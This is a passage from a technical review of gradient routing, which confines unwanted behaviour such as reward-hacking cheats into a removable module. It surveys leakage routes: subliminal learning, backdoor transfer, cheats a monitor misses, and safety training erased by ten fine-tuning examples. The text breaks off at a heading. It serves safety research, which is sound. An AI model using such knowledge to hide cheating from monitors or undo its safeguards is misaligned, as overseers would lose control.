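With the module on, training optimises only the combined output, so the module and the kept parameters can divide the work of the unwanted behaviour between them, as well as that of the wanted task. For example, the module might detect an opportunity to cheat and send a signal to later layers. The kept neurons there could learn to act on that signal from cheats that the monitor missed. Ablation would remove the signal but leave the neurons that respond to it. The ablated model would then pass an ordinary test, but a little further training might restore the cheating, since only the trigger would have to be rebuilt.

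Adaptation can also push the other way. This happens in a version of the toy model where half the examples are honest, with a target of 0, half are flagged cheats, with a target of 1, and nothing in the input distinguishes them. Flagged cheats raise f. Honest examples lower both r and f, because the full model's output is above their target. Nothing raises r, so it falls below zero and keeps falling, while f keeps rising and the sum r + f settles at 1/3. After ablation, the model would show less of the behaviour than before training.

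This might help explain why Ward and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model cheated less than the untrained model when the prompt told it to cheat, though that is a guess. If so, part of the low cheating rate comes from an opposing tendency in the kept parameters. Anchor training limits both kinds of adaptation.

### Wanted data that teaches the same skills

Even with a perfect monitor and a complete mask, the kept parameters can learn what an undesired behaviour needs from harmless examples. Cloud and colleagues saw this in a small network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstructs the images from them. When they trained it on only the digits 0–4 or only 5–9, the 32 numbers it learned to produce were still good enough to reconstruct the digits it had not seen, because strokes and curves are useful for every digit.

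Routing digits 0–4 to one half of the 32-number encoding and 5–9 to the other separated them only when training also included a penalty on large values, added to encourage each half to specialise. With the penalty, a new decoder trained on the half meant for 5–9 could reconstruct those digits but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4.

The same overlap exists in text. Roland and colleagues trained a model on children's stories after removing several topics, including deadlines. It still predicted deadline stories as well as an ordinary model that was 65% of the way through training. The GRAM model, with its deadline module removed, did as well as an ordinary model at 61%. Most of its remaining ability therefore probably came from the other stories, but anyone comparing that ability with zero would have counted it as a failure of the mask.

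### Text written by the full model

The remaining route for leakage begins with data that looks harmless. In 2025 a team led by Alex Cloud, who also led the original work on gradient routing, reported an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. A "teacher" model, with a system prompt that makes it obsessed with cats, continues sequences of random numbers. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest without the system prompt. The student then says "cat" more often when asked for its favourite animal.

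*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises the original explanation, which is that when a student and teacher share the same initial parameters, learning from the teacher's outputs moves the student in a direction aligned with the teacher, under suitable conditions. In a simplified version, let the student start at θ and let the teacher be θ + d, where d is a small change that carries the trait. On any input, their outputs differ by about Jd, where J holds the sensitivity of each output to each parameter. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its first step is ηJᵀJd, where η is the step size. The component of this step along d is proportional to |Jd|², which is never negative, so the student does not move away from the trait, whatever the input is about.

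For a student with different initial parameters, d has no particular meaning. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) similarly argues that both models must share the internal structures that turn a bias into a slight shift in unrelated outputs, or training on those outputs will not give the student the same bias. But a shared start is helpful rather than strictly necessary. In models with 160 million parameters, Tang and colleagues compared each student with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. When teacher and student began as the same model, 97% of students favoured the target animal more than every control did, and the median gain among those students was 35 percentage points. With different initial parameters and a different order of training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

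*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which capabilities and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger switches on) passed between models in the same way as a preference for cats passes through numbers, so the effect may be relevant to reward hacking. The paper also warns that the usual experiments cannot distinguish a student that acquires the teacher's preference from one that acquires only the concept of the animal.

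Applying this to routing is an inference, but a natural one, because the full model can act as the teacher and the ablated model as the student, and the two differ only in the module. In GRAFT, the full model writes the attempts at the training task. If an honest, unflagged attempt carried faint traces of the module, the kept adapter might learn the unwanted behaviour from it.

Most of the other conditions fail there, however. The full model both writes the attempts and learns from them, so teacher and student hardly differ. The advantages of the unflagged attempts in a group add up to zero, so training moves the model towards some attempts and away from others rather than imitating them all. Traces of the module would spread only if they were more common in well-rewarded attempts, as they might be if some of those were undetected cheats. In the anchor steps, the model writes its text with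 the module off, so the module cannot leave traces. In the supervised experiment, frontier models, quite possibly from other companies or laboratories, wrote the records. The Qwen model in training did not, so the strongest form of the effect should not arise.

The conditions hold much better if a developer fine-tunes the ablated model on good answers from the full model, for example to repair damage after ablation, because the student then imitates a teacher with the same origin. The simple argument still does not carry over completely, because the student no longer has the module's parameters and cannot move along d. It can only change the kept parameters, which may or may not be able to reproduce the module's effect. Two full-matrix adapters on the same W would be the worst case, since any change to one has the same effect as that change to the other. Separate neurons should make the transfer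 less direct.

The strength of the effect is hard to predict. Nief and colleagues found it fragile in models with four to seven billion parameters. One model answered "wolf" 9% of the time before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model with a strong preference for wolves, it answered "wolf" 1% of the time with LoRA adapters of rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256. Removing the system prompt used in training reduced the rank 32 figure to 13%, and the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the parameters without Adam, though in a much smaller model. The dependence on prompts offers a routed model little protection if it keeps the same system prompt after release.

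Having the ablated model write its own repair data is safer only if the full model does not also score each token. Tang and colleagues trained student models on text the students had written, using the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The students still picked up the teacher's preference, and training repeatedly on a few hundred distinct texts produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 texts did.

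## Continual learning experiments that give each task its own parameters

Many of these leaks happen because wanted and unwanted examples can change the same weights. Parameter isolation avoids this by reserving weights for each task. Researchers have tested it since at least 2016, mostly on game-playing agents and image classifiers. It protects old tasks very well, but only if the right weights are switched on when the network runs.

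### Three ways to reserve weights

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, gave every task a network of its own, which they call a column. After training the first column, they froze it and added a second with random starting weights. Each layer of the new column receives signals from both columns:

h₂ = f(W × previous layer of column 2 + U × previous layer of column 1)

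Here h₂ is the layer's output and f is a fixed nonlinear function. Training on the second task changes only W and U, and no signal travels from the new column to the old one, so the old column computes exactly what it did before, however long training lasts. Deleting the new column would restore the original network exactly.

The new column can still use what the old one learned. Rusu and colleagues tested this on altered versions of the video game Pong, with flipped, noisy or recoloured screens. They measured scores during training as a percentage of a fresh network's scores. Networks with two columns averaged 209%, while ordinary fine-tuning, which overwrites what the network learned on the old game, averaged 181%. Across pairs of different Atari games, the two methods were about equal, at 132% and 133%. The drawback is that every task needs a whole new column, although the new columns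 used only a fraction of the capacity they added.

*PackNet* (Mallya and Lazebnik, 2017) fits several tasks into one network of fixed size. The method trains the network on the first task, sets the smallest 50% or 75% of the weights in each layer to zero, briefly retrains the rest to recover lost accuracy, and then freezes them. Training on the next task changes only the zeroed weights, though the network also uses the frozen ones. The method repeats these steps for each further task and stores a mask that records which weights each task uses.

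PackNet was tested on an image classifier that had been trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and then learned to recognise bird species, car models and flowers. Zeroing half the weights to free them for the new tasks raised the ImageNet error from 28.4% to 29.3%, and learning the three tasks did not raise it further. With Learning without Forgetting, a method that lets new tasks change the shared weights, the ImageNet error rose to 39.2%. But PackNet has fewer free weights left for each new task, and the error on car models was 16.0% when cars were added first and 19.9% when they were added third.

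The third method, hard attention to the task (HAT), learns which neurons to reserve. Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*, gave every neuron a gate for each task, with a value that training pushes towards 0 (off) or 1 (on). During later tasks, the method multiplies the gradient of the weight from neuron j to neuron i by

1 − min(aᵢ, aⱼ)

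where a is the highest value that a neuron's gate has had on any earlier task. A weight is therefore frozen only if earlier tasks used the neurons at *both* ends. If they used i but not j, the new task may change the weight freely, because the gates switch j off whenever an old task runs. The same reasoning applies to ablation. A weight leading from a removable neuron to a kept one can change without affecting the ablated model, since it no longer carries any signal.

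Serrà and colleagues trained networks on eight image tasks in random order. Their score, the forgetting ratio, is 0 for a network that does as well as one trained on all the tasks together and −1 for one that does no better than guessing. After the eighth task, HAT scored −0.06, progressive networks −0.11 and ordinary training −0.66. Progressive networks cannot forget, so their −0.11 reflects how well they learned the tasks in the first place, with the same total number of parameters as the other methods.

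### Where the protection runs out

HAT has trouble learning new tasks in longer sequences. *AdaHAT* (Wang, Bo and colleagues, 2026) trained it on 20 handwritten-digit recognition tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. Accuracy on old tasks fell by only 0.1 percentage points on average, but accuracy on new tasks was about 30 points lower than that of networks trained on each task alone. In a run with 50 tasks, the network had almost no free weights left by about the eighth task.

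On small colour photographs, by contrast, HAT's accuracy on old tasks fell by 46 points. Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference. One possible cause is that they used a ResNet-18, a network that normally contains batch normalisation layers. These layers rescale signals using running averages, which would keep changing as new tasks arrive even if the surrounding weights were frozen. Mallya and Lazebnik avoided the problem by freezing these layers after the first task. If this is the cause, changes to a few shared numbers can undo much of the protection that a mask gives the rest of the network.

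AdaHAT loosens the mask by letting new tasks update the reserved weights, but with gradients at no more than a hundred-thousandth of their normal strength. On the 20 digit tasks, this raised average accuracy from 68% to 80%, while forgetting rose from 0.1 to 14.7 points. The effect was probably this large because Adam's rescaling largely cancels any constant reduction in the gradient, unless the gradient becomes extremely small. A mask of nearly zero may therefore be much less safe than a mask of exactly zero for routing with Adam.

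### The dependence on task identity

All three methods require knowing which task is being done in order to select the column, mask or gates. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) examines how much this matters. Suppose a network learns to tell 0 from 1, then 2 from 3, and so on. There are three ways to test it. In the first, the network is told the pair and has to choose between its two digits. In the second, it isn't told the pair and only has to decide whether the digit is the first or second of its pair, which it can do without identifying the pair. In the third, it has to identify the digit from all ten, so it has to infer the pair as well.

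They ran all three kinds of test on photographs from 100 classes, split into ten tasks. The table gives the final accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | Task given | Task withheld but not needed | Task must be inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate small network for each task | 76.8 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 76.3 | 21.7 | 8.2 |
| Replay of stored examples | 76.4 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
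| Ordinary training, one task after another | 61.4 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| Training on all tasks together | 78.8 | 46.9 | 49.8 |

All the networks shared some frozen early layers. When the test identified the task, using an otherwise separate network for each task scored only two points lower than training on all the tasks together, and most methods that shared more weights did worse than the separate networks. Without that information, the separate networks could not run, because nothing determined which one to use.

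Elastic weight consolidation protects earlier tasks less strictly, by penalising changes to the weights that mattered for them. It always runs the whole network, so it can be tested without the task's identity. When the network had to infer the task, the method did hardly better than ordinary training. Van de Ven and Tolias (2019) had already found the same pattern on handwritten digits in *Three scenarios for continual learning*. The method's accuracy was 98.6% when the task was given, 64.0% when it was not given but did not have to be inferred, and 20.0% when it had to be inferred.

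van de Ven and colleagues suggest that such methods preserve each old distinction but never learn to compare classes from different tasks. Replay allows that comparison by mixing stored examples of old tasks into later training. Another approach is to train each task's part of the network to recognise inputs that do not belong to it, as *A Multi-Head Model for Continual Learning via Out-of-Distribution Replay* (2022) does with HAT's masks.

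### A monitor as the source of task identity

In gradient routing, the monitor's flag takes the place of the task's identity. *Supermasks in Superposition* (2020) distinguishes between methods that receive the identity during training and methods that receive it at test time. Routing needs the flag during training, but once the developer has deleted the module, the model has only one configuration and needs no identity at test time. The collapse in the table's last column is therefore not a direct prediction for deployed models.

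Routing requires the identity of each *training* example. Continual learning methods have relied on similar information. *Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes* (2018) points out that the methods of its time required a signal when the task changed during training. A monitor that flags examples for routing, however, is sometimes wrong.

Such errors do more lasting damage in routing. If a continual learning system receives the wrong task at test time, it uses the wrong weights for that answer only. If the monitor misses an unwanted example during training, the example changes the kept parameters, and ablation does not undo that change. In a method like GRAFT, if the monitor flags a harmless example, the example trains only the removable module, so ablation discards what the model learned from it.

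Absorption can work only if the removable module responds to unflagged cheats as it does to flagged ones, which amounts to inferring the task. The table shows that this inference can fail badly when tasks arrive one at a time. But routing trains on mixed data, which gives the network a chance to learn to tell tasks apart. Replay and training on all tasks together gave much better results, which suggests that mixing helps, though neither method was tested with missing labels.

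### Adapters on language models

For language models, the natural way to isolate tasks is to train a separate adapter for each one. Roland and colleagues, for instance, compare GRAM with LoRA adapters that they trained separately on a shared base model. These adapters have separate parameters, but any two that are switched on together still act on the same signals.

Orthogonal adapters, such as those in O-LoRA, are meant to reduce this overlap. Suppose two adapters add B₁A₁ and B₂A₂ to the same matrix, and training keeps A₂A₁ᵀ = 0. If an input consists only of directions that the first adapter responds to, it has the form x = A₁ᵀc for some list of numbers c. The second adapter then adds

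B₂A₂x = B₂A₂A₁ᵀc = 0

Real inputs also have components in other directions, so the second adapter can still change how the model does the first task. Orthogonality also does not determine what each adapter learns from a mixed set of examples, which is the main difficulty in confinement.

In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, Sheikh (2026) tested whether a new adapter protects what an earlier one learned. Sheikh started with Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a language model that could already solve most of the test problems, and trained LoRA adapters on the model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems. A "drilled" version was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and a "once-trained" version on 4,480 solutions once each. Both then solved about 95% of 221 held-out competition problems.

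Next, Sheikh trained both versions on everyday instructions unrelated to mathematics. In one set of runs, Sheikh kept training the same adapter. In the other, Sheikh merged the old adapter into the base weights, froze them, and trained a new adapter on top. Sheikh ran a mild stage, with one pass through 8,544 instructions, and a harsher one, with only 20 updates but three times the learning rate. The table gives the percentage of the mathematics problems that each version solved afterwards.

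| Later training | Adapter | Drilled | Once-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Same | 86.0 | 94.8 |
| Mild | New | 96.2 | 95.2 |
| Harsher | Same | 59.3 | 94.7 |
| Harsher | New | 86.4 | 95.1 |

In the mild stage, the new adapter protected the drilled version completely. Sheikh had wrongly predicted that the drilled version would still lose at least five points more than the once-trained version. In the harsher stage, the drilled version did lose 9.4 points more, although adding a new adapter was still much better than continuing to train the old one. These results come from a single run on one set of drilled problems. The new-adapter runs also used different software, but when Sheikh continued training the old adapter in that software, the drilled version still lost 6.7 points in the mild stage.

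Sheikh's explanation for the benefit comes from the form of a LoRA update. If a training step changes the factors B and A by ΔB and ΔA, the correction BA changes by about

B × ΔA + ΔB × A

so larger factors make the same step move the model further. Repeating the solutions had enlarged the drilled adapter's factors, and later updates moved its weights 1.6 times as far as those of the once-trained version. A new adapter starts at the same small size in both versions. This does not explain why the drilled version was still more fragile with a new adapter, and Sheikh does not present it as a proven cause.

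Training a new adapter left the old weights unchanged, but the drilled version still lost accuracy in the harsher stage because the adapter altered the signals passing through those weights. Deleting the adapter would have restored the earlier model exactly. In a third stage, which trained the model to give bare answers to puzzles, even the once-trained version fell to 13% with a new adapter. Freezing weights therefore preserves a skill, but the model may not show it unless the later module is off.

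Skills can also survive in weights that later training changes. In the runs that continued the old adapter, five updates of reasoning training closed 98% of the gap that the harsher stage had opened between the two versions. This is encouraging for continual learning, but it would be a problem if a developer wanted to delete the skill.

### Separate modules need not do separate jobs

Two modules in a network do not necessarily take on different jobs. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a network from two groups of 100 neurons and gave each group a different handwritten digit. The network had to return one of the two digits, depending on whether they had the same parity (both odd or both even). Each group could specialise in its own digit, since the only information it needed from the other group was whether that group's digit was odd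 or even.

They varied the number of connections between the groups from one in each direction to all 10,000, and measured specialisation in three ways. On two of the measures, the groups began to specialise only when fewer than 1% of the possible connections were present. On the third, specialisation rose substantially only below about 11%. With more connections than that, the groups' functions were largely mixed, even though the groups were defined as separate.

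For one of their measures, Béna and Goodman wanted to retrain only the output weights of one group and test how well it could recognise each digit. Accuracy was high even when the rest of the network was random and untrained, so it was not evidence of what the group had learned. They had to add a bottleneck of five neurons before the output to get a meaningful result. A researcher who retrains part of an ablated model needs a similar safeguard, such as a comparison with a model that never learned the behaviour.

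*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) describes earlier work that penalised connections between groups of neurons. The penalty produced separate clusters of weights, but these did not reliably specialise more than groups in ordinary networks. According to the paper's summary of more recent research, specialisation may also depend on the network's design and on limits to its resources.

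Their own method makes groups of neurons compete. For each image, only the group with the strongest response stays on, and an extra term in the loss encourages the network to choose confidently and use the groups evenly. Images from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, went to the same group about three times as often as expected by chance. Accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's. When all the groups stayed on during training, they still specialised, but they relied on one another and were not suited to working alone.

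Most routing methods, including GRAM and GRAFT, leave the modules densely connected. On this evidence, densely connected modules will not separate wanted from unwanted behaviour by themselves, so the separation has to come from the flags.

### Predictions for confinement

Protecting a task's weights from later training does not keep the other weights from learning the same skill. This is the most important weakness in the analogy with continual learning, because deleting a set of weights removes a behaviour only if the remaining weights have not learned it too.

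In their PackNet experiments, Mallya and Lazebnik trained only a new output layer for recognising birds on the original ImageNet network, before reserving any of the network's other weights for the task. The resulting network correctly identified 63% of the test birds among 200 species, compared with 77% for a network fully trained on birds. This transfer is useful in continual learning. But if recognising birds were the unwanted capability, deleting the weights reserved for it would leave most of it easy to recover by training a new output layer.

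With that limit in mind, these experiments suggest several predictions:

- If a developer freezes all the kept parameters before any unwanted training begins, deleting the module will restore the earlier model exactly. Training both parts together gives no such guarantee.
- Where the monitor misses examples, separate modules will not prevent leakage unless absorption works.
- A module that is too small will leak. In continual learning, a lack of free weights makes the network learn the new task badly. In routing, the kept parameters can learn from unflagged examples whatever the module has no room for.
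- Small gaps in a mask can matter a great deal, especially with Adam or with normalisation layers that all the data can change.
- Without anchor training, the kept parameters are likely to work less well after ablation.
- If wanted data teaches much of the same skill, the ablated model will relearn the unwanted behaviour quickly even when the routing has worked perfectly.

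## Continual learning experiments on interference in shared parameters

Confinement depends partly on how training changes weights that several tasks share, such as the kept parameters that unflagged examples update. Continual learning researchers have studied these changes mainly as forgetting, and have found that a network can fail completely at a task while still containing the knowledge required for it.

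### Overlapping gradients

When a model takes a small training step of size η on a new task, its loss on an old task changes by about

change in old loss = −η × (old gradient · new gradient)

The dot means multiplying the two gradients parameter by parameter and adding up the products. The step damages the old task if the sum is negative and helps it if the sum is positive.

In a simple example, a model has two weights, 0.5 and 0.4, multiplies each by an input and adds the results. In the old task, the inputs are 1 and 1 and the correct output is 1. The model outputs 0.9, so with the loss ½(output − target)², the old gradient is (−0.1, −0.1). In the new task, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the correct output is 0. The model outputs 0.5, so the new gradient is (0.5, 0), and the dot product of the two gradients is −0.05. A step of size 0.1 on the new task lowers the first weight to 0.45 and the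 old task's output to 0.85. The formula predicts that the old loss will rise by 0.005, and the actual rise is 0.00625. If training continues until the model has learned the new task, the first weight reaches 0 and the old task's output drops to 0.4.

Sharing weights does not always cause damage. If the new inputs are 1 and −1 and the target is 1, the new gradient is (−0.9, 0.9) and its dot product with the old gradient is zero, so training changes both weights but leaves the old output at 0.9. If the inputs are 1 and 0 and the target is 1, the dot product is +0.05, and the first step improves the old output to 0.95. A positive dot product is a concern for confinement when the "old task" is the unwanted behaviour, because training on an ordinary example then strengthens that behaviour in the kept parameters.

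Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) derived the formula in *Collaborative Parameter Learning* and tested it on language models. They trained each model on benchmark questions it had got wrong and counted how many of the questions it had got right were forgotten. They then took the previously correct questions whose gradients opposed those of the training questions and divided them into thirds by strength of opposition. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, a Qwen model with seven billion parameters forgot 36.0% of the third with the strongest opposition and 0.9% of the third with the weakest.

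In that test, the old and new gradients conflicted on 50.4% of the parameters, about what chance would give. The damage therefore came from the size of the conflicts. The negative products of the two gradients added up to −1,242, while the positive ones added up to only +710. These totals do not show whether a few weights caused most of the conflict. When the researchers froze the conflicting parameters, the model forgot none of the old questions and learned more of the new ones, but finding those parameters requires the old questions during training.

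Gradients overlap most when the two tasks use similar internal signals. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught a model which countries some invented places were in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers. Training on a million new facts lowered accuracy on facts the model already knew by 39 percentage points when the names resembled real ones, but by no more than 4 when they were random identifiers. With 10,000 facts, the researchers also tried mixtures of the two, and the drop shrank from 10.3 points to 7.2, 3.8 and 2.1 as the names became less like real ones.

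### Knowledge that survives a collapse

A drop in accuracy does not prove that a model has lost the underlying knowledge. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people, then on questions about the same people. Next, they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

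To find out whether the model still knew the old facts, they took copies from different points in training, trained each on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. A model that had lost a person's birthday could not relearn it from other people's birthdays. Yet accuracy on the untrained half was nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and 96% at the end of training on the new people. The model had mostly lost the ability to use its knowledge to answer these questions. The researchers call this a loss of task alignment, and they call the whole effect spurious forgetting.

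A similar pattern appeared in the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which at first refused every harmful request in a standard test. Training on ten examples designed to make it an absolutely obedient agent reduced its safety score from 100% to 0%, and training on ten refusals then raised the score to about 99%. This shows how quickly a tendency can return, but it is weaker evidence than the biography test that the original tendency survived. Refusals are much alike, so ten examples might have taught the model to refuse anew. The biography test rules out that explanation because each answer is different.

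Freezing the lowest layers while the model learned about the new people raised its final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%. Mixing in 20% of the old data raised it to 77%. Much of the accuracy was therefore still lost even with the lowest layers frozen.

### A common shift and a fact-specific drift

Sometimes the old knowledge becomes usable again without any training on old data. *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) explains this by separating two simultaneous changes. A common shift moves the internal signals for all the old facts in the same direction, while a fact-specific drift moves each fact's signals differently.

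Suppose the right answer to an old question scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores 3. If training on new facts adds 4 to the scores of a group of answers that includes the wrong one but not the right one, the model gets the question wrong. It also fails on every other old question where the right answer led that group by less than 4. Subtracting 4 from the group's scores fixes all of these errors. Drift, by contrast, changes the lead by a different amount for each question, so no single correction can fix the errors it causes.

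Palit and colleagues first studied a small network that stores facts as pairs of a key (the subject) and a value (the answer). Each key has the form

key = √α × μ + √(1 − α) × e

where μ is the same for every fact, e is random and different for each one, and α sets how similar the keys are. The network learned two sets of facts, A and B, whose answers came from different halves of the vocabulary. It then trained only on new facts with answers from B's half.

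At first, all the new facts push towards the same half of the vocabulary. Because every key contains μ, this push also moves the hidden signals for the old facts, at a rate of roughly

−α × average gradient at the hidden signals of the new facts

Other answers outscore those from A's half, so recall of A collapses. The network also has a normalisation step that keeps the overall size of each signal fixed, so as the common shift grows, the part of the signal that distinguishes one fact from another shrinks. Early on this helps with the new facts, because that part still points to wrong answers. Once the network has learned the right ones, the shift becomes a hindrance, so training reverses it and recall of A partly returns. Meanwhile, the drift accumulates and slowly erodes recall of the old facts. Without normalisation, recall of A never recovers.

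The same sequence appeared in an eight-layer transformer that learned biographies of 4,000 invented people and then of 500 new ones. Subtracting the average change in answer scores across old facts of the same type from each fact's scores removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. When the new answers came from both halves of the vocabulary, the transformer forgot slowly and steadily from the start.

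The researchers then tested OLMo 2 1B, a language model trained on real text, and tracked 422 facts it already knew. When they trained it on invented people with randomly chosen employers and cities, its recall of the old facts collapsed and then recovered. When they trained it on real products and their manufacturers, recall kept falling. They explain that a product's type gives a clue to its manufacturer, so the common shift stays useful and training never reverses it.

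Even so, much of the old knowledge remained. The researchers subtracted the strongest single direction from the change in each weight matrix in the transformer layers. This brought back most of the old facts in the product experiment, while subtracting a random direction of the same size had no effect. The correction also reduced recall of the new facts. The experiment used only one pretrained model, and the two kinds of new facts differed in other ways, so the survival of the knowledge is more certain than the reason recovery failed for products.

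### Which weights cause the forgetting

In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) tested which weight changes cause forgetting, which measuring how far the weights move does not show. They trained several English-capable models on 40 million tokens of Korean text, freezing one group of weights at a time, and measured how much this reduced forgetting, defined as the rise in loss on English and code.

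Much of the forgetting came from the output embeddings, the rows of numbers a model uses to score each possible next token. The researchers froze the parameters in these embeddings that had the smallest gradients, as estimated by Adam. To check that this did not work simply because it froze many parameters, they tried freezing the same number of parameters elsewhere. The table gives the percentage of forgetting each choice removed.

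| Model | Output embeddings | Input embeddings | Rest of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 31.4 | 2.6 | 11.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 33.7 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 37.0 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 31.3 | −1.0 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 51.0 | Same table as output | 12.3 |
| Pythia-160M | −6.2 | 9.8 | 28.5 |

Pythia-160M is the exception. It broke down at the learning rate used for this comparison, and its loss on the old material rose by about 3.1. When Han and colleagues reduced the rate to a thirtieth, freezing the same kind of output embeddings removed 68.8% of the forgetting. The breakdown therefore explains the exception better than the model's small size does.

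The output embeddings are damaged because many tokens that English text and code need are rarely or never the correct next token in Korean text, so almost every prediction adjusts their rows slightly to make them less likely. These gradients are tiny but consistent, and Adam enlarges them into full-sized steps. Adam's divisor includes a small constant, ε, that limits this enlargement. Raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ for only the output embeddings removed 39–68% of the forgetting in seven settings, usually without reducing what the model learned. With a LoRA adapter and a learning rate ten times that of full fine-tuning, also training the output embeddings increased forgetting 23-fold.

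Repairing the output embeddings afterwards reversed less than 5% of the forgetting. Removing the drift that the rows shared hardly helped, and removing the rest of their changes made forgetting 1.6 to 2.4 times worse. Han and colleagues conclude that those other changes had compensated for the drift. Palit and colleagues had more success with a similar correction, but they applied it to different weights after training on different data.

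The new data also affects where forgetting happens. When Han and colleagues trained the two larger Pythia models on English instructions, freezing the output embeddings removed at most 2.7% of the forgetting, while freezing the MLPs removed 28–40%. The comparison did not control for the number of frozen parameters. Kaplan and colleagues got a similar result with new facts in a question-answering task. Training only the MLPs taught the model 94% of the new facts and left it with 78% accuracy on old ones, almost the same as training everything. Training only attention left it with 93% accuracy on the old facts but taught it just 1% of the new ones. Freezing the MLPs may therefore have reduced forgetting largely by keeping the model from learning the new data.

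### Updating few, rarely shared parameters

If overlap causes forgetting, a model should forget less when training changes only weights that other inputs rarely use. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, tested this on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. They replaced one MLP with a memory of a million slots, each holding a list of trainable numbers. Every token reads only a few slots, and each update changes only the 500 with the highest scores:

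score = share of this batch's reads × log((N + 1)/(n + 1))

Here N is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison, and n is the number of those batches that read the slot. With N = 1,000, the logarithm is log(1) = 0 for a slot that every batch reads, so that slot scores zero however often the new text uses it. For a slot that only nine batches read, the logarithm is about 4.6.

After the model learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another, its performance on a separate set of questions fell by 11% with the memory method, 71% with LoRA and 89% with ordinary fine-tuning. Choosing memory slots only by how often the model read them while processing the new text caused more forgetting, so avoiding widely shared slots helped. The main comparison used plain gradient descent for the memory method and a version of Adam for the others, but the memory method still caused less forgetting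 when all of them used Adam.

The method blocks gradients in almost the same way as the original gradient routing code, but it chooses weights by how the model uses them. This reduces interference without labels. However, it does not confine unwanted learning to a part that a developer could delete, because any text can update any slot.

A newer test found a less favourable trade-off. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) added memory layers to an already trained model with half a billion parameters, then trained it on medical exam questions. The table shows accuracy after this training, in per cent.

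| Method | Medical questions | General trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.4 | 25.6 |
| Sparse memory | 36.9 | 25.2 |
| Sparse memory with adjustable strength | 37.8 | 22.3 |
| LoRA | 39.0 | 19.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8 | 16.3 |

The first sparse version forgot almost nothing but also learned the least. The version that learned more also forgot more, so learning less may explain part of the advantage.

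### From forgetting to leakage

These experiments suggest three predictions about ablation. Each requires some inference, because the experiments measured the loss of wanted skills rather than the leakage of unwanted ones.

A bad score after ablation does not prove that the unwanted knowledge is gone. In studies of forgetting, Zheng and colleagues and Palit and colleagues showed directly that knowledge can survive a collapse in accuracy. The same is probably true of ablation, since the kept parameters may hold knowledge that the model can't use without the removed module's signals. Training on harmless data might bring that knowledge back, as training on unrelated new facts did in OLMo 2. A test run before the repair stage could therefore miss behaviour that appears afterwards, which is one reason to run relearning tests on routed models.

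Damage from ablation can also look like successful removal. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) replaced several MLPs with untrained memory layers, and the model immediately got worse and needed further training to recover. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, replacing MLPs reduced trivia accuracy to about 18–21% even after such training, although the experiments were not meant to remove trivia knowledge. These results show that replacing MLPs does damage, but not whether the lost knowledge was hidden or erased. They suggest that deleting a routed module could shift the signals reaching later layers and temporarily hide knowledge stored in those layers.

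The third prediction, that weights outside the routed layers can carry leakage, requires the largest inference. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) describes how every new token changes the shared attention weights in models that otherwise send tokens to separate groups of MLPs. But weights that cause forgetting do not necessarily store what the model learns. In Han and colleagues' Korean experiments, freezing the low-gradient output embeddings prevented much of the forgetting without reducing learning, while freezing some weights in the rest of the network reduced learning by 9–41%. Trainable output embeddings therefore seem more likely to damage wanted skills than to store unwanted ones.

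Open attention layers may be a greater risk for tendencies than for facts. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, training attention alone taught the model the question-answering format but almost no new facts. However, even a small opening elsewhere might be enough for the model to learn facts. In two of three examples Lin and colleagues examined, the model learned the answer when just 25 memory slots were updated per step.

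## Experiments that confine memorised text and single facts

*Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) proposed a method for language models that reproduce private or copyrighted passages word for word. The developer sets aside some neurons, called memorisation sinks, for text the model sees repeatedly, and each text always activates the same small set of them. Unlike the sparse memory that Lin and colleagues tested, this method fixes in advance which parameters the developer will delete. After training, the developer deletes all the sinks and keeps the shared neurons.

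### Removing memorised text after ordinary training

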